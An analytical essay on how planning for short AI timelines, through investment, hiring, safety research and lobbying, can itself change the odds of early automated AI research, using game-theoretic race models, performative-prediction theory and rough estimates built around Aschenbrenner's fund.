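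The same thing happens with risks that have several stages. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg) describes three layers of defence: preventing catastrophes, responding before they become global, and surviving those that do. If the risks of getting past each layer multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, as the reference entry *Defense in depth* notes. For example, if those risks are 20%, 50% and 10%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Halving one of these risks lowers that chance to 0.5%, and halving another lowers it to 0.25%, so the second improvement removes only half as much risk as the first.

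Adding the benefit of preparation alone to the benefit of prevention alone therefore overstates what they achieve together. A funder who expects others to prepare well for short timelines has somewhat less reason to prevent them, and one who expects prevention to succeed has less reason to prepare. For small efforts the overlap hardly matters. If the safety programme had no side effect, it and the campaign would together gain 2.58, while their separate gains add up to 2.7.

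Preparation can also fail. Briys, Schlesinger and Graf v.d. Schulenburg (1991), in *Reliability of Risk Management*, show that insurance and self-insurance may stop being substitutes when self-insurance can fail. Someone whose sprinklers fail in a fire suffers the full damage on top of the cost of the sprinklers. A person with little insurance may therefore spend less on sprinklers to avoid that worst outcome. In the AI example, if the large preparation effort has only a 50% chance of working, the average gap after it is 37.5 rather than 25. Halving the probability then saves about 5.6 instead of 3.75. Prevention is therefore worth more when planners are less confident that their safety measures will work.

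Planners need not choose only one approach. *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026) studies how to combine the two when no insurance is available and each can change the cost of the other. In a company defending itself against hackers, prevention and recovery may compete for the same staff, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. But an upgrade that helps with both can make them cheaper together. Similarly, in AI safety, researchers designing containment plans aren't available to work on a treaty, but better tests of dangerous capabilities could support both.

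The best combination also depends on how a planner measures risk. One common measure, Value-at-Risk, is the loss that a planner can be, say, 95% confident of not exceeding. At that level, it is zero whenever the chance of a catastrophe is below 5%, however bad the catastrophe would be. Chong finds that planners who use this measure should choose only prevention, only preparation, or neither. Another measure, Tail Value-at-Risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. If the catastrophe has a 3% chance, this average depends on both its probability and its severity, and a mixture of preparation and prevention can be best. A government that aims only to keep the risk of an AI catastrophe below some threshold may therefore stop preparing once it meets the target, even though preparation would still help.

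A very cautious planner may also have a sound reason to prefer preparation. Courbage and colleagues report that, in the standard model with one possible loss, more risk-averse people always spend more on reliable self-insurance, but not always on self-protection. If the loss happens despite self-protection, the person bears the loss and has also paid for the protection. In the foundation's case, the campaign leaves the hard scenario at 20, while the programme raises it to 24. A planner who cares mainly about the worst outcome could choose the programme for that reason, even after counting its effect on the odds.

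### Small and uncertain effects

A single researcher has little effect on when AI research becomes automated, but that effect still counts because their effect on how well automation goes is also small. Suppose someone does a thousandth of the safety programme's work and has a thousandth of its effects. They raise the value of the hard scenario by 0.004 and its probability by 0.002 percentage points. The first change raises expected value by 0.0012, and the second lowers it by about 0.001. The effect on the odds therefore cancels about five-sixths of the benefit, a slightly larger share than for the programme as a whole.

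Whether the contribution does more good than harm therefore depends on the ratio between its two effects, not on its size. In this example, for each unit of value that a small action adds to the hard scenario, a rise of 0.6 percentage points in that scenario's probability cancels the gain. The objection is right about a researcher whose work helps with safety and gives companies almost nothing they can use to move faster. It is much weaker for someone who helps a leading company raise money or train more capable models. The claim that the scenario will happen anyway is a separate argument, because it depends on whether others would make up for the person's absence.

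Some actions probably won't change the odds but have a small chance of changing them a lot. A lobbyist may have one chance in 10,000 of deciding whether a law passes, and that law would change the probability of the hard scenario by 20 percentage points. The average change is 0.002 percentage points, the same as for the researcher.

Leaving out an action's effect on the odds amounts to estimating it at zero, so a planner can't avoid guessing by objecting that nobody knows how large the effect is. Zero may be the best guess if the action is as likely to lower the odds as to raise them, or if the planner can't tell which scenario is better. The second case is close to Taylor and MacAskill's position on 2027 and 2035. But a large investment in a leading AI company is far more likely to speed the company up than to slow it down, so zero isn't the best guess there.

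Planners use leverage estimates even though those are also uncertain. Someone who accepts rough guesses like those in Levin's calculation on Multiplier would be inconsistent to reject an estimate of the effect on the odds just because it is uncertain.

A rough range is often enough. If the foundation believes its programme would raise the chance of the hard scenario by at most one percentage point, the programme gains at least 0.74 and the foundation does not need a more precise figure. If the range runs from zero to four points, it includes the break-even rise of 2.6, and the result could be anything from a gain of 1.2 to a loss of 0.64. The average may still favour the programme, but the foundation has good reason to find out more before it commits the money. It could examine how similar programmes have affected companies' investment and release dates, and start from that record when its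 evidence about this programme is weak.

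## Allowing for how others react

The foundation's safety programme raised the odds of early automation because investors responded to it by putting more money into AI companies. Many of a planner's effects on the odds depend on how other people respond, which can make an effect much larger than it first looks or cancel it.

### Forecasts that change what they describe

The sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy", wrote in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that it begins as "a false definition of the situation" and leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example is an invented bank, sound and well run, in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its debts. Depositors rush to withdraw their money before it runs out, and the rush ruins the bank. Whoever started the rumour can then point to the failure as proof of having been right all along.

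Merton also described two countries whose officials believe war is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones and stockpiles weapons, until the expectation of war helps cause it. He mentioned the opposite case, a prediction that keeps itself from coming true, only in a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy". *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks mistaken because the measures worked.

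Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first, which is too narrow for AI scenarios. A forecast that gives a scenario a 20% chance isn't false just because the scenario does or doesn't happen. But people acting on the forecast could raise that chance to 30%, just as the depositors made their bank more likely to fail by withdrawing their money.

A public forecast can be correct even when people's reactions to it change the outcome. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions made accurate economic forecasts generally impossible, but *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) showed that he was too pessimistic. Suppose a forecaster announces a price P, suppliers react, and the actual price is R(P). The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Such a P always exists if prices stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a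 small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Finding the correct forecast is harder than proving that it exists. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know how people will react to every possible announcement, including how much they will believe it. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that when the outcome is uncertain, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

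Reactions can also change abruptly at a threshold. Suppose a government will limit AI research if an official forecast puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 above 30%, and the limits would cut that chance from 40% to 10%. No single forecast is correct, because any number above 30% triggers the limits and is then too high, while any number at or below 30% doesn't trigger them and is too low. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be right on average in such cases by choosing at random between numbers on either side of the threshold. Here that would mean announcing 30% two times out of three and 31% the rest of the time. Full automation would then happen about 30% of the time, as announced, although its chance on any given occasion would be either 40% or 10%.

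### When effort follows the forecast

The same reasoning applies to planners who divide their effort according to a forecast. Suppose the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 is 20% plus half the share of effort that planners devote to that scenario. Their effort raises the chance because some of it goes into investing in leading companies or into research that makes those companies' systems more useful. Suppose also that planners match their effort to the forecast, so that if the forecast is 30%, they devote 30% of their effort to the scenario.

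A forecaster who ignores these reactions says 20%. Planners then devote 20% of their effort to the scenario, which raises its chance to 30%. When the forecaster changes the forecast to 30%, the planners respond again and the chance rises to 35%. Another round raises it to 37.5%. If this continues, the forecast converges to 40%, the solution to p = 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the forecast.

That forecast is accurate. If many worlds like this one existed, the scenario would happen in 40% of them. But half of that 40% comes from people acting on the forecast, and checking the forecaster's record would not reveal this. One would have to estimate how likely the scenario would be if nobody planned for it.

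In this example, the reactions of others also double the effect of any one planner. If a foundation moves an extra percentage point of the field's total effort to the 2028 scenario, this directly raises the odds by half a point. As the forecast rises, others shift effort to the scenario too, and the odds rise by one point in total. In general, if each point of effort adds b points to the odds, with b between 0 and 1, the reactions multiply the direct effect by 1/(1 − b). The multiplier is 2 at b = 0.5 but only about 1.1 at b = 0.1, so the reactions add little when feedback is weak.

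Other people's reactions can also shrink an effect. Suppose the scenario has a 60% chance if nobody does anything, and effort goes into preventing it, so that its chance is 0.6 minus half the share of effort. If the share of effort again equals the forecast, the forecast settles at 40%, as before, but acting on it has cut the danger by a third instead of doubling it. An extra point of prevention now lowers the chance by only a third of a point, rather than half a point, because others relax as the forecast falls. The forecast of 40% is accurate in both cases, but the people who acted on it may deserve opposite judgments, because they made the scenario more likely in the first case and less likely in the second.

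Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and people who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect traffic on it are hermits. AI planning involves both. Investors often follow other investors into a company, but funders who look for neglected work may leave a field when a large foundation enters it. To judge whether an action will have more or less effect than it seems, a planner can start by asking whether trackers or hermits will respond to it.

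### Accurate forecasts and good outcomes

Machine learning researchers study these effects under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower may default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two kinds of good forecast, stable and optimal. A forecast is stable if, once people act on it, no other forecast would fit the resulting outcomes better. A forecast is optimal if no other would have a lower average error when each is judged by the outcomes it would itself bring about.

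In the first feedback example, 40% is the stable forecast. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the scenario happens and 0 if it doesn't. On this measure, announcing 40% has an average error of 0.24. Announcing 0% would have an average error of only 0.20, even though it would be wrong, because the scenario would still have a 20% chance. If the chance without any effort were 30%, the stable forecast would be 60%, again with an average error of 0.24. The forecaster could then cut the error to 0.20 by announcing 100%, which would raise the scenario's chance to 80%.

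A forecaster rewarded only for accuracy may therefore gain by exaggerating, because an exaggerated forecast can make the outcome easier to predict. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don’t guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that the forecaster can score points by describing the world correctly or by making it more predictable, and that these two aims conflict.

Neither stability nor low error measures how good the scenario is. Suppose, as in the foundation's case, that early automation is worth 20 and later automation 70. If nobody plans for early automation, its chance is 20% and the expected value is 60. If planners match their effort to the forecast, its chance is 40% and the expected value falls to 50, unless their work improves the scenario. The work would have to raise the value of early automation from 20 to 45 to make up the loss. Planners who want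 the best outcome should therefore compare the results of different amounts of effort rather than match their effort to an accurate forecast.

### When expecting a race is a reason to race

Races between AI developers depend even more on what people expect each other to do. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to race or hold back. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same table.

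| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Each developer's best outcome is for both to hold back, and its worst is to hold back while the other races. If q is the probability that the rival will race, racing is worth 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q on average, and holding back is worth 4(1 − q). Racing is therefore better if q is above 1/3. If both hold back or both race, neither gains by changing course alone, so these are the two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice.

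A developer who sees a 30% chance that the rival will race should hold back, because holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. At 40%, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6. An adviser whose warnings raise the estimate from 30% to 40% can therefore start a race that neither developer wanted. Raising it from 5% to 15% would not do this. Public warnings are riskier than private ones because the rival hears them too. If the rival concludes that the first developer is about to race, it has its own reason to start.

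The argument fails if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, because the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer does better by racing, whether the rival holds back (5 rather than 4) or races (2 rather than 0). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had held back. The race is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, because each would have raced even if sure that the other wouldn't. Reassurance therefore doesn't help. Preventing the race requires changing the payoffs, for instance with penalties or by sharing the benefits of AI more evenly.

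Whether fear of a race can cause one therefore depends on whether a developer would rather race alone than have everyone hold back. Seeing developers race doesn't show which they prefer, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares the AI race to one between cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Grace warns that people who assume their rivals are committed to racing use that assumption as a reason not to try to coordinate with them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than people think,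 and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

### What the RAND model assumes and finds

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published a model that contains both games. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. One country wins the race to develop AGI and gets A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as losing control of the AI.

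If only one country accelerates, its expected winnings rise by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If that gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, like the one in the first table above. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

| Payoff to one country | c = 4 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline | 6 | 6 |
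| It accelerates alone | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| Only the other accelerates | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Both accelerate | 2 | 4 |

When c is 4, accelerating is better for a country only if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to accelerate. When c is 2, accelerating is always better.

Work that makes a race less dangerous can also make one more likely, even if it does nothing to speed up AI. Suppose that, in this example, safety researchers halve the loss from a hasty project, from 4 to 2. If the countries were already racing, each gains 2. But if they were holding back, both now have a reason to race, and each ends up with 4 instead of 6.

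Abraham and colleagues also studied a version in which the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, and earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. If c is 2 and each country sticks to one pace, mutual restraint can last only if the returns from holding back together exceed those from accelerating alone by a large enough margin. The margin needed is about 0.04 if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but rises to 1.6 if the chance is 80%, because the countries then expect to collect the ordinary returns for only a short time. So in a prisoner's dilemma, officials who come to believe that AGI will arrive soon have more reason to race.

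The model assumes that a single accelerating country brings the full cost on both, so the other adds no danger by joining in. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium however large c is. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work could change. If c is 4 and a second accelerating country would add a further cost of 3 for both, mutual acceleration would be worth −1, less than the −0.4 from holding back while the rival accelerates. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

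### More competitors, and rivals who watch each other

In an older model, the danger does grow with each new competitor. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity e ranges from 0, if a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

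A team that cuts its safety a little is slightly more likely to win, but it also makes a disaster more likely if it would have won anyway. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so this added risk of disaster matters less to its decision and every team takes more risk. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance is 1/2 with two teams and 4/5 with five. Halving the enmity, e, would remove the risk with two teams and lower it to 3/5 with five.

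If all the teams learn how capable everyone is, the risk here rises from 1/2 to 2/3 with two teams and from 4/5 to 5/6 with five. Extra teams don't always increase the risk, though. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting corners, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams are competing, so their model can't show whether expecting a race creates one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop AI and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a slower, fixed rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If this risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibrium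 is pacing, where the firms keep in step with safety research. At levels of risk in between, both are equilibria.

In one example from the middle range, the leading firm slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival slows down once it has caught up, both firms stay safe from then on. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety and would have done about 1.5% better by racing from the start. The rival races until it catches up in both cases, so the leader can't tell from its early speed whether it will slow down later.

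Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer, because a firm that breaks the arrangement can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, since firms that match its pace can then develop AI faster. A safety programme can therefore make a race more likely if it makes racing less dangerous, or less likely if it lets careful developers move faster.

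Rivals may also be unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race towards superintelligence or pause. In some cases both race, in some both pause, and in others trust determines which of these happens. In a further case, the leading state pauses because it expects to win even at a careful pace, while the other races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. There, the leader may still pause if convinced that its rival will race, and the rival will still race if convinced that the leader will pause.

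### "It will happen anyway"

People who join or help fund an AI race often say that it would happen without them. This claim is worth checking because, if it is even partly true, their effect can be much smaller. For example, the foundation's purchase of shares in an AI company would raise the chance of early automation by 0.1 percentage points if nobody else supplied the money. If other investors would have supplied 80% of it, the purchase raises the chance by only 0.02 points.

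The reply is strongest when the number of places is fixed and many similar people want them. An engineer who turns down an ordinary job at a leading company probably changes little about how fast the company moves, because it will hire the next applicant. The same is true of an investor in a share issue that has far more buyers than shares. The reply is weak when a company has failed to find other backers or needs a rare skill. It also fails for someone who founds a new AI company if the existing ones carry on as before, because the founder adds a competitor instead of replacing one. And if a replacement arrives a year later, the work is still delayed by a year, which matters a lot if the question is whether AI research becomes automated by the end of 2028.

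Well-known people are also hard to replace because their choices can influence others. If a respected safety researcher joins a company, investors and other researchers may take it as a sign that the company is responsible, and decide to invest or join. The company could fill the post with someone equally skilled and still not get the same endorsement.

Anyone who uses the reply also has to apply it to the good they expect to do. A safety researcher may say that the company would build its next model without her, and that her safety work there will be valuable. Both can be true only if her replacement would speed the company up as much as she would but do less for safety. If her replacement would do as much for safety, most of the benefit of her taking the job disappears, along with most of the harm.

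Even if other states or companies will race anyway, that may not be a reason to join them. It is a reason in RAND's model, because the first country to accelerate already brings on all the harm and a second adds none. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, each additional team increases the danger when no team knows its own capability. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while if the risk is high enough, even if its rival never stops racing.

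The reply that something would happen anyway is most misleading when many people rely on it at once. Suppose a company needs money from ten investors to build a data centre that would raise the odds of early automation by two percentage points, and twenty are willing to pay. Each can truthfully say that the company would build the centre without them, but if eleven pulled out, it couldn't. Each investor's separate effect is therefore zero, although together they are responsible for the full two-point increase.

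Adding up individual effects can also give a total that is too low but not zero. Suppose μ and e are both 1, there is no information about capability, two teams are racing, and three more groups are thinking of entering. Each group assumes that the other two will enter anyway, so it compares a race of five teams with a race of four and finds that its own entry raises the risk of disaster from 75% to 80%. The three increases add up to 15 percentage points, but the three groups together raise the risk from 50% to 80%, an increase of 30 points.

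Someone who acts alone and doesn't influence the others can still be right to count only their own effect. But that figure is wrong for a decision that changes what the whole group does. A career adviser with thousands of readers, or a funder whose grants other funders copy, should count what all of those people will do in response. The three groups could also each promise to stay out if the other two do, or they could merge and enter as one team, which would limit the rise in risk to about 17 points.

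Merton described how white trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they broke strikes, which the exclusion itself had helped to cause. Shut out of the unions and many jobs, thousands of Black workers had taken the work that employers offered them during strikes. Merton reports that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit Black workers, although a single union could have argued that strikebreaking would continue whatever it did, as long as the other unions kept excluding them.

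## Estimating how far short-timeline plans speed up AI development

People who plan for short timelines can speed up AI development by investing in the leading AI developers, working for them, doing safety research that also improves the developers' products, and campaigning for data centres to be built faster. There is little evidence on how large these effects are, but each depends on conditions that a planner can check, and simple arithmetic puts rough limits on some of the effects.

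### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast short timelines, called for the spending that would make them possible, and then raised money to profit from it. In June 2024, soon after OpenAI fired him from a research job, he published a 165-page essay called "Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead". The Free Press quotes his forecast that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and be smarter than his readers by the end of the decade. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted governments and investors to recognise how soon artificial general intelligence could arrive and what was at stake if the United States fell behind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy capacity to beat China. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described AI as an industrial process that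 needed giant new computing clusters and power plants, and would soon need new chip factories.

He then started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) put its size at more than $1.5 billion. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it later grew to $45 billion, borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. In July 2026 the shares it held fell, its banks demanded more collateral, and it sold most of its listed shares at a discount to Citadel, a larger fund. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) puts the estimated loss for that month at $30 billion.

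By November 2026 the fund managed more than $10 billion, mostly in private investments, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*. About half of that was a stake in Anthropic. Hedgeweek puts the fund's earlier size at only "more than $20bn", but Aschenbrenner told investors that he had lost 67% in July, and a 67% loss of $30 billion implies that the fund started with about $45 billion. His forecast has become more specific since the crash. In a letter of 24 November, he forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028" and reported that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Dina (2026), *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

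### Money for leading developers

An investment speeds up a developer only if the money reaches it. Someone who buys listed shares usually pays the previous owner, not the company. Much of Aschenbrenner's fund went into listed companies such as the chipmaker SK Hynix and the data-centre operator CoreWeave. Heavy buying can help such companies indirectly, because a higher share price lets them raise more money when they issue new shares, but this help disappears if the price falls again. At the end of September 2026 the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that provides computing power for AI. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that those shares fell 58% in October.

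Private investments are more likely to supply new money. According to *Aschenbrenner makes quick return after near-collapse of Situational Awareness* (2026), the fund invested $100 million in an unidentified company in July 2026 and another $400 million in August, days after the fund nearly collapsed. If the company issued new shares for both investments, it had $500 million more to spend.

The Anthropic stake is harder to judge. It was worth an estimated $5 billion before Anthropic's stock market listing, but that includes gains since the fund bought it, and Anthropic received only what the fund paid for newly issued shares. During the July crisis, Aschenbrenner tried to sell $3.5 billion of the stake to other investors. If the sale had gone through, the money would have gone to his fund, not to Anthropic.

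A generous estimate can treat the whole $5 billion as new money that Anthropic spent on computing in a single year. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 1% more computing power is worth about four days of growth. The general formula is:

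days gained = 365 × ln(1 + extra share of computing power) / ln(2.5)

Suppose other investors would have supplied 80% of the money anyway, so the fund added $1 billion. Suppose also that the chance of fully automated AI research rises by 15 percentage points a year around the date in question, or about 0.04 points a day. The result depends on whose spending determines how fast AI develops.

| What sets the pace | Extra computing | Time gained | Rise in the odds |
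|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry, spending $750 billion a year | 0.13% | Half a day | 0.02 points |
| One leading company, spending $50 billion a year | 2% | Eight days | 0.3 points |

Only the $5 billion and the growth rate come from published estimates. The other inputs are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that progress depends on computing power alone. If progress also depends on new ideas that money can't buy quickly, the investment speeds up development less. The difference between the two rows matters more than either figure. An investor who buys a company's new shares because they believe it is well ahead should expect an effect closer to the second row.

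### New staff and useful safety research

Forethought expects that on short timelines the AI safety field will be short of skilled people rather than money. That is a reason to recruit quickly, and some recruits will go to the leading companies. A recruit speeds up a company if the company needs people more than computing power and couldn't soon have hired someone as good. If a rare researcher makes a company 0.5% faster for a year, that saves about 1.8 days and, on the assumptions above, raises the odds by 0.07 points. If the company would have found an equally good researcher three months later, the effect is a quarter as large.

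AI agents are changing how much a new employee adds. According to Aschenbrenner's letter, as reported by 晓静 (2026) in *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*, OpenAI's research organisation now gets about eight days of work from AI agents for each day of human work, up from 0.7 in May 2025. An ordinary engineer adds less when agents can do the same job, but a researcher with unusually good judgement may add more, because they can now direct more labour with each good decision.

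Safety research can speed up AI development even when the researcher doesn't want it to. This happens only if the research makes products more useful or cheaper to build, the company puts the gains into faster development, and the improvement comes sooner than it otherwise would have. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

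That was a big commercial gain from work done for safety, but it may not have shortened timelines much. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that simpler techniques worked nearly as well and that companies had growing reason to adopt this one anyway. If he is right, the safety researchers are responsible only for how much sooner companies adopted it.

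The link is more direct when AI systems do the research themselves. A company will let agents run experiments unattended only if it trusts them, so a better way of catching their mistakes can save researchers' time as well as reduce risk. An emergency plan for shutting down a dangerous system, or a test that only a regulator will use, does much less to speed up the company's research.

### Faster building of data centres

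A campaign for faster construction affects the whole industry, so it could speed up AI development more than a single fund's investment would. But the campaign matters only if permits or electricity hold the leading developers back more than a shortage of chips or money does, and if the data centres open in time. A law that Congress passes in late 2027 can't do much for AI research by the end of that year, though it could affect research in 2029.

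For example, suppose a law lets a tenth of all new computing capacity open six months early, and chips are available to fill it. If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, there would be about 6% more of it, putting it a little over three weeks ahead of schedule. On the same assumptions as before, that adds about 0.9 percentage points. An advocate with a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting the law passed would add 0.009 points on average.

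Companies have asked for such help. Transformer reports that OpenAI, in its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster. The plan, published in 2025, calls for removing regulatory barriers and fast-tracking AI infrastructure. A political committee launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

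None of this proves that the lobbying changed the plan, and belief in short timelines may have had little to do with it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction". The administration still wanted rapid construction because it hoped to spread American technology around the world. Under President Biden, officials who took short timelines more seriously restricted China's access to advanced chips, which slowed some developers. Belief in short timelines can therefore lead to policies that speed up AI development or policies that slow it.

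### Revenue, falling costs and measured progress

Companies would probably have built most of today's computing capacity even if nobody had planned for short timelines, because customers pay for AI. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. By his count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. A bank can base a loan for a data centre on those sales without a view on when AI will automate research.

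Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given score on a test of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. Uses of AI that were unprofitable in 2024 can now make a profit, which gives companies another reason to build AI.

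AI systems also speed up their own development. 晓静 reports that METR, an independent evaluator, estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were improving at clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the speed-up. A company that sees such results has good reason to spend more on research, whatever outsiders forecast.

Growth in computing power before and after the essay also suggests that short-timeline planning was not the main cause. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, before Aschenbrenner published, and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If short-timeline planning had been the main cause, growth would probably have sped up as such planning spread. This evidence is weak because high growth rates are harder to sustain as an industry gets bigger, and growth might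 have slowed even more without the planners.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, as Lutz reports. That is about 15 times the yearly revenue that Todd counted in July for Anthropic and OpenAI combined, so the buyers were paying mainly for expected growth. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises of civilisational change keep attracting investment because they are too vague and distant for anyone to check. The paper analyses statements by AI leaders and doesn't estimate how much investment the promises brought in. Its argument also applies better to vague promises than to a forecast like Aschenbrenner's, which will be wrong if 2028 ends without superintelligence. Investment counts as an effect of short-timeline planning only if it depends on the belief that AI will automate research by 2028,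 and an investor can expect AI revenue to grow tenfold without believing that.

### Accurate forecasts and influential ones

*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes the journalist Stephen Witt, who credits Aschenbrenner with correctly predicting that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the American defence budget by 2027 and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Aschenbrenner also predicted economic growth of more than 10% a year, which has been wrong so far, as the United States is on track for about 3% in 2026.

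Aschenbrenner's correct predictions don't show that he helped cause what he predicted. A forecaster who notices that bigger models work better and that companies are ordering more chips can predict a boom without causing any of it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Aschenbrenner described a boom that had already begun. He dated the surge in investment from the release of ChatGPT and mentioned that Nvidia's shares had jumped 25% after an earnings report a year before.

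His fund's profits are no better evidence of influence. It reported returns of more than 1,000% between late 2024 and mid-2026, but an investor can earn that much by predicting demand that other people create. The July loss is also weak evidence about whether his forecast for 2028 is right. The fund nearly failed because it had borrowed heavily to buy shares that fell when traders began to doubt that AI spending would pay off.

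Todd's scores allow a slightly better test of whether widely held forecasts set the pace of AI. If they did, the many people who expected slow progress should have held it back. But superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also expected too little. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, by the end of 2026, and AI had reached 94% by September.

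Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic in their forecasts. Those forecasts may have been nearly right partly because the leaders control their companies' spending and acted on what they predicted. But they also saw unreleased models and sales figures that other forecasters didn't, which would have given them an advantage even if their beliefs had changed nothing. Todd's scores can't separate these two explanations. A company's budget papers might, if they showed planned spending before and after its leaders changed their timelines. It might also help to study a case in which an influential forecaster changed a predicted date after correcting a mistake in a forecasting model, when nothing new had happened in AI.

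### How much safety would make up for the speed

Suppose a large programme places safety staff at the leading AI companies and invests in those companies. The programme lowers the risk of AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, but it also makes that scenario more likely. In Forethought's note, Taylor's values are 0.21 for the 2027 scenario and 0.27 for the 2035 scenario. If we assume that the chance of avoiding takeover is 80% in the 2027 scenario and 90% in the 2035 scenario, multiplying each value by its chance gives overall values of 0.168 and 0.243, a gap of 0.075.

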